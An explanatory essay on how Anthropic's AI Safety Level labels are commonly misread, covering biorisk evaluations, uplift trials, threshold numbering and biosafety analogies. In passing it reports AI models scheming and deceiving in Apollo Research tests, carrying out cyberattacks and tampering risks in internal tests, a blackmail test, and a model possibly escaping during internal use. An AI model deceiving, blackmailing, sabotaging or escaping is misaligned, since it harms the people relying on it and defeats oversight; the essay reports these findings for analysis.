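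ASL-3 models would also become much more dangerous if their protections failed. In the invented example, a complete failure would double Model A's risk from 1 unit to 2, and raise Model B's from 0.2 units to 200. Two models can pose equally low risk today but rely on their protections to very different degrees. A reader who feels more uneasy about an ASL-3 model for this reason has understood the label well.

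In its February report, Anthropic gave its highest risk rating to new chemical and biological weapons, and that rating has little to do with the ASL labels. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give substantial help with such weapons, and its only current measure against the threat was to keep monitoring its models' abilities. It still rated the risk as low rather than very low, because it thought the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19 and it had not yet worked out in detail what kind of AI help would matter most. The ratings therefore reflect the size of the possible harm and Anthropic's uncertainty, as well as what a model can do.

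The ratings can also change while a model's ASL stays the same. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a summary of reporting by Silicon Angle, describes one such change. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. These incidents don't affect whether a model needs classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

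SC Media described tampering as one of the "smaller hazards", after catastrophic ones such as help with biological weapons. But Anthropic had written in February that the potential impact of such sabotage was "nearly as big" as that of the other threats. The rating for this risk is also the relevant one for anyone worried by the blackmail test, since it concerns models that act against the people relying on them.

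Anthropic also reconsidered another part of the February report. According to The Next Web, the August report "downgrades its own February verdict" and disclosed that bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A rating that depends on protections has to change when Anthropic learns that some of them were not running, even if the models and their labels stay the same.

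## The label read as a measured capability

A reader who knows that an ASL is not a danger rating may still mistake it for a test result. On this reading, "Opus 4 reached ASL-3" means that Anthropic tested the model and found a certain level of ability, as a pianist reaches grade 5 by passing the grade 5 exam. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* used this wording on launch day when it called Anthropic's post an "announcement of Claude 4 Opus reaching ASL-3". The article's next sentence correctly reported that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3.

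Anthropic's documents give this reading a good deal of support. In version 2.2 of its policy, the summary of when Anthropic may deploy a model lists only two cases. Either the model's capabilities are far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2 to be enough, or they "have surpassed" a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. Someone who read only that summary would conclude that any model on sale under ASL-3 had passed a threshold.

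In the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic sorts its biology tests into ASL-3 and ASL-4 evaluations and refers to "ASL-3 capabilities", which makes the level sound like a property of the model. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that someone could try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The label also roughly tracks ability, since Anthropic has applied ASL-3 to every later model that is about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable.

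However, the policy's two-case summary does not cover Opus 4's situation, in which Anthropic did not know whether the model had passed the threshold.

### Three findings, two labels

Anthropic can come to one of three conclusions when it tests a model against CBRN-3, the threshold for significant help to people with basic technical training:

| Anthropic's conclusion | Standard under version 2.2 | Example from May 2025 |
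|---|---|---|
| The model is far enough below the threshold | ASL-2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| The evidence does not settle the matter | ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4 |
| The model has passed the threshold | ASL-3 | None |

If it is undecided whether a model has passed the capability threshold, the policy gives it the same label as a model that has. Applying the higher standard in this case is called precautionary activation.

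In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected there might be "a substantial period" in which its models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. In that case it would choose to apply the stronger safeguards. So a model could properly run under ASL-3 when nobody had shown that it was near the threshold.

The ASL-2 label is closer to a measurement than the ASL-3 label. To keep a fully assessed model under ASL-2, Anthropic has to make a positive case that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A model goes under ASL-3 when that case fails, which can happen because the model is too capable or because the tests are too weak.

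Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and after its launch Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, Opus 4, "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice in getting them right. The system card gives a slightly different history, in which the failure to rule out ASL-3 capabilities "led to our precautionary decision". Both accounts can be true if Anthropic made a plan and then got test results that gave it no reason to change the plan. Anthropic would probably have launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 even if the model had scored somewhat lower.

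In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 protections, and that it might still "remove or adjust" them.

### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic uses rule-out tests, where a poor score lets it conclude with confidence that a model lacks an ability, and rule-in tests, which set a much higher bar and are meant to show that a model has the ability. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests.

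A good score on a rule-out test proves little. Accountants need to be able to multiply, but plenty of people who can multiply couldn't do the job. When a model does well, Anthropic loses a reason to feel reassured but still doesn't know whether the model could help someone through a whole weapons project.

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nearly all the tests concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For radiological and nuclear weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only general results and guidance with the company. Outsiders therefore can't infer a measured nuclear ability from the label.

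These were some of the main results in biology:

| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices planning to obtain a bioweapon, compared with novices who had only the internet | Up to 2.8 times the score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 0.5 rules the ability out; above 0.8 rules it in | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
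| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | The same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

The virology tasks are the best evidence for the view that Anthropic measured the ability. Anthropic developed them with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and a contractor, Signature Science. They require a model with specialist tools to design the steps for obtaining a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored above the threshold at which Anthropic would conclude that a model has the ability on the first task, and in a middle range that calls for further evaluation on the second.

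Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 even though it was in that middle zone on both tasks. No single score determined either model's label, so the company was evidently weighing all its results together.

Other results were less alarming. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the bioweapons questions, although Anthropic distrusted those scores because people had graded the answers by hand. In another test, no model designed virus DNA that would both work and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three of four sets of questions about laboratory work, short of the cut-off, which was all four.

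Opus 4 beat the experts' average of 22.1% on a multiple-choice virology test with images. But Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten that average, and Anthropic had judged that model safe to run under ASL-2, so the result didn't help distinguish the two models.

Anthropic also relied on expert opinion. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning the models, including versions without the usual safeguards. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a bioweapon, but they also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

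### The trial with novices

The first row of the table comes from the test that most resembles the danger Anthropic had in mind. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

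The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing a group's score by the internet-only group's score. The uplift for Opus 4 was 2.53.

An uplift of 2.53 was acceptable under Anthropic's own cut-off of 2.8. The Opus 4 group would have reached 2.8 with an average of 70%, only 7 points higher than it managed, and Anthropic gave a range of 13 points either way for both groups' averages. If those ranges are margins of error, the true averages could be 38% and 50%, which would make the uplift about 1.3, lower than Sonnet 3.7's. They could also be 12% and 76%, which would make it more than 6, well into the range that Anthropic calls a significant added risk. Both extremes are unlikely, but the trial was too small to show clearly which side of the cut-off Opus 4 was on. Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently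 close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

The upper cut-off is also odd, because quite possibly no result could have put Opus 4 over it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that with a control group at 25%, a fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%. That is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale. It had an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means the difference between the two groups' scores, the group using the model would have needed 105%.

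Even a clear result would have applied only to written plans. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and laboratory skill. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans of participants who had Opus 4. Anthropic used a rough probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from trial scores, and acknowledged that it was unsure how the scores translate into risk.

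Ho and Berg compared the published biological tests of eight AI companies and found that they do not provide strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They argued that a low score is a good sign but a high score is "highly ambiguous". The tests mostly leave out physical skills learned by doing and the difficulty of getting access to a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. Ho and Berg doubted that these obstacles were as decisive as some sceptics think, and considered the danger plausible.

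Ho and Berg therefore considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. Someone can agree that the precaution was largely justified without believing that Opus 4 had the ability. They also warned that AI companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities or test for them too little, which is a reason to trust outside evaluators more.

### What Anthropic has concluded since

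Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published four months after the launch, still described the decision as precautionary. It also reported on a small 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. It also found that everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might hold novices back less than many people assume. With eight participants and simple procedures, the trial is weak evidence for either conclusion.

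By then, Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that an "extensive wet-lab trial" it had supported, presumably this one, had left biological risk in the "zone of ambiguity".

In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic said that its models under ASL-3 "potentially do meet" the threshold, and that it had "high uncertainty" about this. The scores had risen a good deal by then. Anthropic's best results on the two virology tasks were 0.89 and 0.912, both above the rule-in line, and Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four sets of laboratory questions. Such scores might have looked decisive nine months earlier, but Anthropic was still uncertain because it did not know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagreed about hands-on skill, and the company could test only stand-ins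 for the dangerous work.

Anthropic had also stopped running the most relevant test, the trial with novices, on its best models. In the column for Opus 4.6, it printed the result for Opus 4. It now reserves the trial for weaker models, where the outcome might decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. It assigned the later ASL-3 labels to its strongest models by comparing their scores on automated tests with those of Opus 4, whose own status it had never settled.

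Accounts of Anthropic's later documents suggest that the company has become more willing to accept that its models have the ability. It now calls the threshold CB-1, which is close to the old CBRN-3 without the radiological and nuclear parts. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings, describes the threshold as "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model.

gentic.news reports that Anthropic found that Mythos 5 met CB-1, and this would be a finding of ability in the full sense. Webull, an investment platform, summarised the August 2026 Risk Report more cautiously, writing that Anthropic "is now acting as though its models have crossed" the threshold. The cautious version matches Anthropic's own statement that it was "treating" Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. A short summary can easily turn "we treat it as having the ability" into "it has the ability", so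 the precautionary wording is the safer guide to Anthropic's models as a group. None of these accounts amounts to a finding about Opus 4.

gentic.news adds that Anthropic introduced protections for CB-2 as well, the higher threshold for new kinds of weapon, although it had concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of it. In that case the company was guarding against an ability that it believed the model did not have. Anyone who works backwards from the protections to the ability would get the wrong answer.

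### A bet that Opus 4 did not settle

The difference between passing a threshold and getting the label caused a problem on a prediction market. People were betting on whether autonomy or potential for misuse would first qualify an Anthropic model for ASL-3, as defined in the 2023 policy. The rules required a clear public statement that Anthropic had trained a model and found that it qualified.

When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, a participant in a prediction market asked whether this settled the bet. The market's creator thought the case was unclear but decided that it did not, citing Anthropic's statement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold. The creator promised to resolve the question as a yes if Anthropic claimed to have passed its CBRN threshold before its thresholds for AI research or for software tasks that take a person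 two to eight hours.

The decision was right on the wording of the question, which asked for a finding, not a label. It must still have frustrated anyone who had bet on misuse. They had correctly predicted which danger would lead Anthropic to use ASL-3 for the first time, and they would have won that day if the question had asked which standard Anthropic applied. Part of the problem was that the market used categories from 2023 that Anthropic had since dropped.

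The autonomy part of the bet was no clearer. Anthropic had two tests for the software checkpoint. Opus 4 passed one, a data-cleaning task, by succeeding in 15 of 46 attempts when 20% was enough, but Anthropic then decided the task had become too easy to rule anything out. Opus 4 failed the other, solving an average of 16.6 of 42 hard programming problems when it needed to solve more than half. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 out of 45, still slightly under half. People who write questions about ASLs would do better to ask which standard Anthropic applies to a model, or whether Anthropic states that the model has passed a named threshold.

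### Whether precaution makes the label uninformative

One commenter on the launch-day forum post was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one that it treats as if it had. The question is fair if the label and the protections are the same in both cases, because the purpose of the distinction is then unclear.

The post had accused Anthropic of breaking a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The commenter asked whether the company had technically kept its word, since it had never determined that Opus 4 passed the threshold. That would be a poor defence, because a company could escape any such promise by leaving its assessment unfinished. The promise most naturally falls due when the company starts acting as though the model has passed.

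Anthropic did not use that defence. Its spokesperson told the post's author that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The author replied that the original promise had also covered tests to give warning that a model was getting close. The author had a point, because although Anthropic ran three biology tests for ASL-4 on Opus 4, two of them had no fixed pass mark.

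The objection has also grown stronger over time. Once the protections are in place, Anthropic has little reason to pay for an expensive trial to find out whether they are necessary, and it no longer runs that trial on its strongest models.

The label indicates how closely Anthropic guards a model, and Anthropic has good reason to guard a model that might help with a bioweapon just as closely as one that certainly would. Similarly, staff should clear a building when the fire alarm rings, whether or not they know there is a fire. A passer-by who sees them on the pavement can conclude that nobody inside was able to rule out a fire, but not that the building is burning.

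The label does give some information about a model's capabilities. Suppose a company tests 20 models, clears 12, can't decide about 6, and finds that 2 have passed the threshold. The 8 it didn't clear go under the higher standard. A model picked at random from all 20 has a one in ten chance of being one the company found to have passed, while a model picked from those 8 has a one in four chance. Most models with the higher label are still undecided cases. A model's system card shows which kind of case it is, and Opus 4's did so on the day of release.

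The missing distinction has also hurt Anthropic. The company had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to press governments and other companies to act. In February 2026 it admitted that this had mostly not happened, and that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case for taking multilateral action". Anthropic could put its own model under ASL-3 because it was unable to rule out the danger, but this was not enough to persuade everyone else.

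## The label read as a score out of four

Axios described Claude Opus 4 as "a Level 3 on the company's four-point scale" in its May 2025 story on the model's launch. The phrase suggests a score of three out of four, with one level above Opus 4. The Post Millennial repeated the phrase and added that Anthropic had never given "such a score".

Axios had put ASL-3 one level below the top, but RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025) called it the company's "highest-tier safety protocol". RTTNews was closer, because ASL-3 was the strictest standard Anthropic had written and put into use. But Anthropic expected to need stricter ones and had never said how many.

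### Where the four comes from

A reporter checking on the day Opus 4 came out would have found plenty of support for reading the label as a score out of four. Anthropic's 2023 summary of the levels has four entries, and the biosafety levels on which Anthropic loosely modelled its own stop at four. Anthropic announced at the launch that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4. The table of thresholds in its policy listed no standard above ASL-4, although Anthropic allowed that AI R&D-5 might need stronger security.

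The last entry in Anthropic's summary of the levels is headed "ASL-4 and higher (ASL-5+)", so it covers more than one level, and four is not the top of the scale. Anthropic explained that it had not defined these levels because they were too far from the systems of the time.

In its first policy, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, "and so on", as quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic was describing a series that it would extend as its models improved. Under version 2.1, reaching a threshold could move a model from one standard "straight to ASL N+2 or higher", skipping at least one level.

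### The history of ASL-4

In September 2023 Anthropic had only a rough idea of what ASL-4 would involve. It thought ASL-4 might depend on "unsolved research problems", such as using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to show that the model was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things.

By March 2025 Anthropic had described two abilities that would probably require ASL-4, but it had still not written the ASL-4 standard. It said ASL-4 security would aim to stop attackers with state-level abilities from stealing the weights, and it promised more information on deployment "in a future update". In the same version of its policy, Anthropic replaced its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance with a promise to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

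When Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, it had not yet chosen the measures ASL-4 would require. It could still rule this out because it had described the abilities that would make ASL-3 insufficient, and it could test for those without knowing what it would do if it found them. But nobody could have said how far ASL-3 was from ASL-4.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined", because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It also wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that "made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. ASL-4's requirements were therefore still open two and a half years after the name first appeared. Anthropic could have made them easy to meet or too hard for any company to meet alone.

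Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has used ASLs only for the protections on its existing models. It identifies future dangers by description, such as "Novel chemical/biological weapons production". There is no fourth level set out for the next model, so a reader can't place ASL-3 one step from the top.

Version 3.4 mentions "SL4", which a hurried reader could mistake for ASL-4. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two of the thresholds. SL4 is a security level from a report by the research organisation RAND, and it concerns only the protection of model weights, not what a model may tell its users.

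### Order without distance

The numbers in ASL labels are ordinal, which means they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. Finishing places in a race work the same way, since the runner in second place may be one second or ten minutes behind the winner. ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2, but the labels don't show how much stricter.

Converting a level to a percentage is misleading because the result depends on how the levels are counted, even when the model and its protections stay the same. Treating ASL-3 as three out of four gives 75%. But the scale starts at 1, so a model at ASL-3 has climbed two of the three steps from ASL-1 to ASL-4, or 67%. Including ASL-5, which Anthropic mentioned in 2023, makes it three out of five, or 60%.

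Anthropic's account of the costs also suggests that the steps were very unequal. The company introduced ASL-3 about 20 months after its first policy, without help from other developers, and called the costs to its operations reasonable. It warned that the measures for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it cited RAND's SL5, a standard meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, which RAND considered "currently not possible". A reader who assumes the levels are evenly spaced would badly underestimate how hard it is to go beyond ASL-3.

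Anyone who reads the label as a score also has to decide whether a higher number is better, as with hotel stars, or worse, as with hurricane categories. The Post Millennial evidently meant its "score" as bad news, but someone used to product ratings could take "Safety Level 3" as praise. Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day. The difference meant that the company was guarding Opus 4 more closely, not that either model had done better on a shared safety test.

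### Threshold numbers and ASL numbers

The Capability Thresholds in versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy had numbers too, and these are easy to confuse with ASLs. The table sets each threshold beside the standards that it required:

| Threshold | Deployment Standard | Security Standard | Written case about models with unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Not required |
| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Not required |
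| AI R&D-4 | No increase required | ASL-3 | Required |
| AI R&D-5 | No increase specified | At least ASL-4 | Expected |

The two weapons thresholds have the same numbers as the security standards they require, but the AI research threshold is numbered one higher than its standard. A headline announcing that Claude had "reached AI R&D-4" would therefore have sounded as if the model had reached a fourth safety level. If the model had been Opus 4, which was already under ASL-3, its label would not have changed, but Anthropic would have had to publish a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals nobody intended.

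Anthropic didn't explain in its changelog why the AI research thresholds start at 4, but it wrote that the update was meant to clarify which thresholds required more than its "current ASL-3 standards". The written case was one such extra requirement, so the 4 may have meant "something beyond ASL-3". If so, it was an unfortunate choice, because "ASL-4" already meant something else.

People close to the policy also made this mistake. In an online discussion after the launch of Opus 4, a commenter writing as a member of Anthropic's staff listed CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the company's ASL-4 thresholds. Other participants pointed out that AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, and a commenter from Anthropic's side conceded that the terminology was confusing.

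One participant thought the mismatch exposed a weakness in the policy. Anyone able to run many copies of a model at AI R&D-4 would have a large workforce of junior researchers, yet the policy required no new protection against misuse at that point. The participant worried more about misuse of such a model than about the model's own goals, for which Anthropic did require a written case. Readers could easily have missed the lack of new protection because the "4" in the name suggests a fourth level of it.

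A model could also have needed different standards for security and deployment. Under version 2.2, a model that could do a junior researcher's work but knew little about weapons would have needed ASL-3 security but only the ASL-2 Deployment Standard. Calling it "ASL-3" would overstate its protection against misuse, and calling it "ASL-2" would understate its protection against theft.

The thresholds also don't form a single scale, because they differ in who needs the help as well as in how much help the model gives. For CBRN-3, Anthropic asked what people with no specialist expertise could achieve in up to a year, with funding and full access to the model, compared with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. For CBRN-4, it asked whether a team with the skills of new PhD biologists could come close to a world-class state bioweapons programme.

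In AI research the change is greater still. Anthropic defined AI R&D-4 by a job, and AI R&D-5 by the speed of the whole field. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if effective training compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average yearly growth by multiplying three factors:

- 4.2 for the growth in computing power used in training
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
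- 3 for improvements made after the main training

The product is about 35, so two years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A thousandfold increase in effective compute and the work of a junior researcher can't be measured in a common unit, so the gap between the two levels can't be measured here either.

Version 3 removed this source of confusion by giving the thresholds names instead of numbers, but readers will still find the old numbers in system cards and news reports from 2025.

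### Comparisons with other companies

Straight Arrow News extended the comparison to the whole industry, writing that nobody had judged any other AI program to be as risky. If this means that no other company's model had an ASL-3 label, it is true but barely informative, because only Anthropic assigns ASLs and it assigns them to its own models.

Comparing labels across companies made more sense in 2023. Anthropic wrote then, "Current LLMs, including Claude, appear to be ASL-2", which placed competitors' language models on the scale too. It also hoped that the policy would become "a standard across frontier labs", meaning the companies with the most advanced models. If that had happened, one company's ASL-3 might have been comparable with another's.

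Within a few months of Anthropic adopting its framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted ones that Anthropic describes as "broadly similar". Since October 2024, an ASL has also been the name of a set of safeguards that Anthropic applies, so a rival's model can't have one, however dangerous or safe it is.

A missing label is not evidence that a model is low-risk, just as a film never submitted to a ratings board may still be unsuitable for children. If readers treat ASL-3 as the worst mark in the industry, a company that tests carefully and takes precautions openly will look more dangerous than one that does neither. That would give companies a reason to keep quiet about their precautions.

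The launch coverage did include one comparison between companies' models. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested an early version of Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model the group had encountered. Axios reported that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. This finding is much better evidence than the ASL-3 label that Opus 4 stood out from other models, but it concerns deception in an early version, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 because of weapons risks.

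Comparing two companies' models properly would require running the same tests on both and examining each one's safeguards. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which also don't use ASLs, partly address this by setting out what any developer should have to argue once its models reach a given threshold. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

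### Claims that Claude Mythos is "ASL-4"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than its predecessors, and gave access only to selected partners. Several websites concluded that the model had reached the next level. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Anthropic's Decision to Withhold Mythos Reveals About Frontier Lab Governance* described the decision to limit access as "grounded in its ASL-4 safety protocols". AI Prompt Packs wrote that Mythos's skill at cyberattacks, including a 73% success rate on expert-level security challenges, had made it "trigger ASL-4". Nopex, a vendor's blog, discussed the model under the heading "Why Anthropic Triggered Its Own Safety Level" and explained the levels in language close to the 2023 summary.

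Someone who reads the label as a score out of four would naturally infer that a model Anthropic would not sell to the public must be a 4, because Anthropic had sold Opus 4 to the public under ASL-3.

A footnote in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview contradicts this. Anthropic wrote that the decision to withhold the model from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The main reason was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wanted organisations that maintain important software to use that ability for defence first, and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

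This ability would not have led automatically to ASL-4 under the older policy either, because version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks and mentioned only ASL-3 as a possible response to them.

By the time of the Mythos card, Anthropic had also stopped using ASLs for its thresholds, so a model could no longer "trigger ASL-4" by crossing one. Anthropic instead gave a separate judgment for each risk. It judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones to be low, with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

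Other websites gave the same model a different number. TechSociety's *Claude Mythos Preview* labelled the model "ASL-3" and explained this as "high catastrophic risk", although Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. WaveSpeed (2026) handled the question better by noting that the system card assigned no specific ASL and that secondary reports mentioned both ASL-3 and ASL-4.

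The number 3 is the more plausible of the two for the protections on Anthropic's strongest models, because thezvi later complained that even Model 2 had only ASL-3 precautions.

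## The label read as a biosafety containment class

In its 2023 policy and its public announcement, Anthropic wrote that ASLs were "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Anyone who has seen pictures of scientists in air-fed suits could think of an "ASL-3 model" as a sort of digital virus, sealed in a facility that ordinary people can't enter.

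Some writers have described the two schemes as more alike than Anthropic did. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Biosafety Levels* calls the biosafety scheme "the direct institutional model for AI Safety Levels". Pastor dropped the word "loosely" and wrote that the company had pledged not to release certain models until safety protocols "could contain them". A reader who sees "contain" and "hazardous materials" in neighbouring sentences will probably picture a model locked away, though Pastor can't have meant that, because the article covered a model that had just gone on sale.

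Readers could also have got the idea of containment from Anthropic. Its 2023 policy has a category of "containment risks", which come from "merely possessing a powerful AI model". Anthropic gave the examples of a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping by itself during internal use. It called the measures against these risks "Containment Measures", and they later became the Security Standard. Anthropic also first used ASL-3 because of concerns about biological weapons, so the label appeared in news stories that were already about pathogens.

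### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety specialists use two separate classifications, and both usually run from 1 to 4. A risk group describes how dangerous a biological agent is, and a biosafety level describes the precautions in a laboratory. The risk groups in the table come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose guidelines cover research with engineered genetic material. The examples of precautions come from *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the main US manual from the biosafety association ABSA International.

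| Number | Risk group (the agent) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, and clean work surfaces |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious, often with prevention or treatment available | Limited access, and an enclosed, ventilated cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol |
| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may be available | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inwards, and a cabinet for all work with live agents |
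| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no prevention or treatment | Full-body suits with their own air supply, airlocks, and a sealed inner shell |

Each biosafety level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Anthropic copied this by making the measures for each ASL "cumulative above the previous level".

Risk groups and biosafety levels have matching numbers because they share a history. The fourth edition of the US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, traces its format to an older booklet that classified disease agents by hazard, and to the idea of sorting both agents and laboratory activities into four classes. A Risk Group 3 agent does not always belong in a level 3 laboratory, but the matching numbers make it easy to assume that it does.

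Official guidance differs on how closely an agent's risk group determines its containment level. The Public Health Agency of Canada links the two most closely, writing that the risk group "generally dictates" the containment level, with some exceptions. NIH treats the risk group as a starting point, and the final level may be the same, higher, or lower. Researchers look up the agent's group, then consider the planned work, the quantity of the agent, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine exists. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* adds that laboratories can safely handle some Risk Group 3 agents at level 2 under certain conditions.

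The current US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" its core principle in the foreword. This means the precautions depend on what people will actually do with the agent. The foreword adds that no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions.

The World Health Organization went furthest, replacing the numbered levels in its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020) with three sets of measures: core requirements for all laboratories, heightened controls, and maximum containment. In the foreword, WHO admitted that earlier editions had led to the "misconception" that an agent's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. A laboratory now chooses its measures after assessing the agent, the procedure and the skill of its staff, because the agent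 alone doesn't determine the risk. In WHO's example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory workers until they come into contact with the blood.

### One virus, three sets of precautions

HIV shows how this works in practice. NIH, which shortens "biosafety level" to BL, recommends different precautions for different work with the virus:

| Work with HIV | Laboratory | Practices and equipment |
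|---|---|---|
| Handling blood, body fluids or tissue samples | BL2 | BL2 |
| Producing research quantities, handling concentrated virus, or doing anything that may create droplets or aerosols | BL2 | BL3 |
| Working with concentrated virus on an industrial scale | BL3 | BL3 |

The virus is equally dangerous in all three rows. A technician testing a blood sample handles a small amount in a closed tube, while industrial production involves large volumes of concentrated virus, and an accident could expose workers to far more of it. HIV therefore has no single biosafety level. The middle row itself combines two levels, one for the room and another for the working practices.

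As with HIV, the containment level for other viruses depends partly on the work being done. Laboratories may grow dengue viruses at BL2, but NIH recommends a higher level for experiments that infect animals with them. WHO (2021) pointed out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while those who isolated the live virus needed heightened controls.

### "A BSL-4 virus" and "an ASL-3 model"

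BSL-4 describes a laboratory's containment measures, such as suits and airlocks, but people also apply the label to what is inside, as in "a BSL-4 virus", and are understood. Carrying the virus into a school kitchen would not make it less deadly or turn the kitchen into a BSL-4 laboratory. Similarly, "an ASL-3 model" applies to the model a label for its safeguards, such as classifier guards and limits on who can access the weights.

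In a 2023 footnote that allowed "ASL-3 model" as a colloquialism, Anthropic compared "ASL-N" to BSL-N, which it described as "a specification of safety measures". The comparison supports reading an ASL as a set of protections rather than a danger rating, because biologists rate danger separately, using risk groups.

Anthropic's first policy had no counterpart to the risk group. "ASL-3" had to name both the danger and the precautions, which is roughly the confusion WHO was trying to clear up. Since October 2024, when Anthropic restricted "ASL" to safeguards, the two schemes have lined up better. This is how they compared under version 2.2 of the policy:

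| | Biosafety | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the thing itself | Risk group | Capability Threshold |
| Precautions around it | Biosafety level | ASL Standard |
| Judgment that connects them | Risk assessment | Capability Report |

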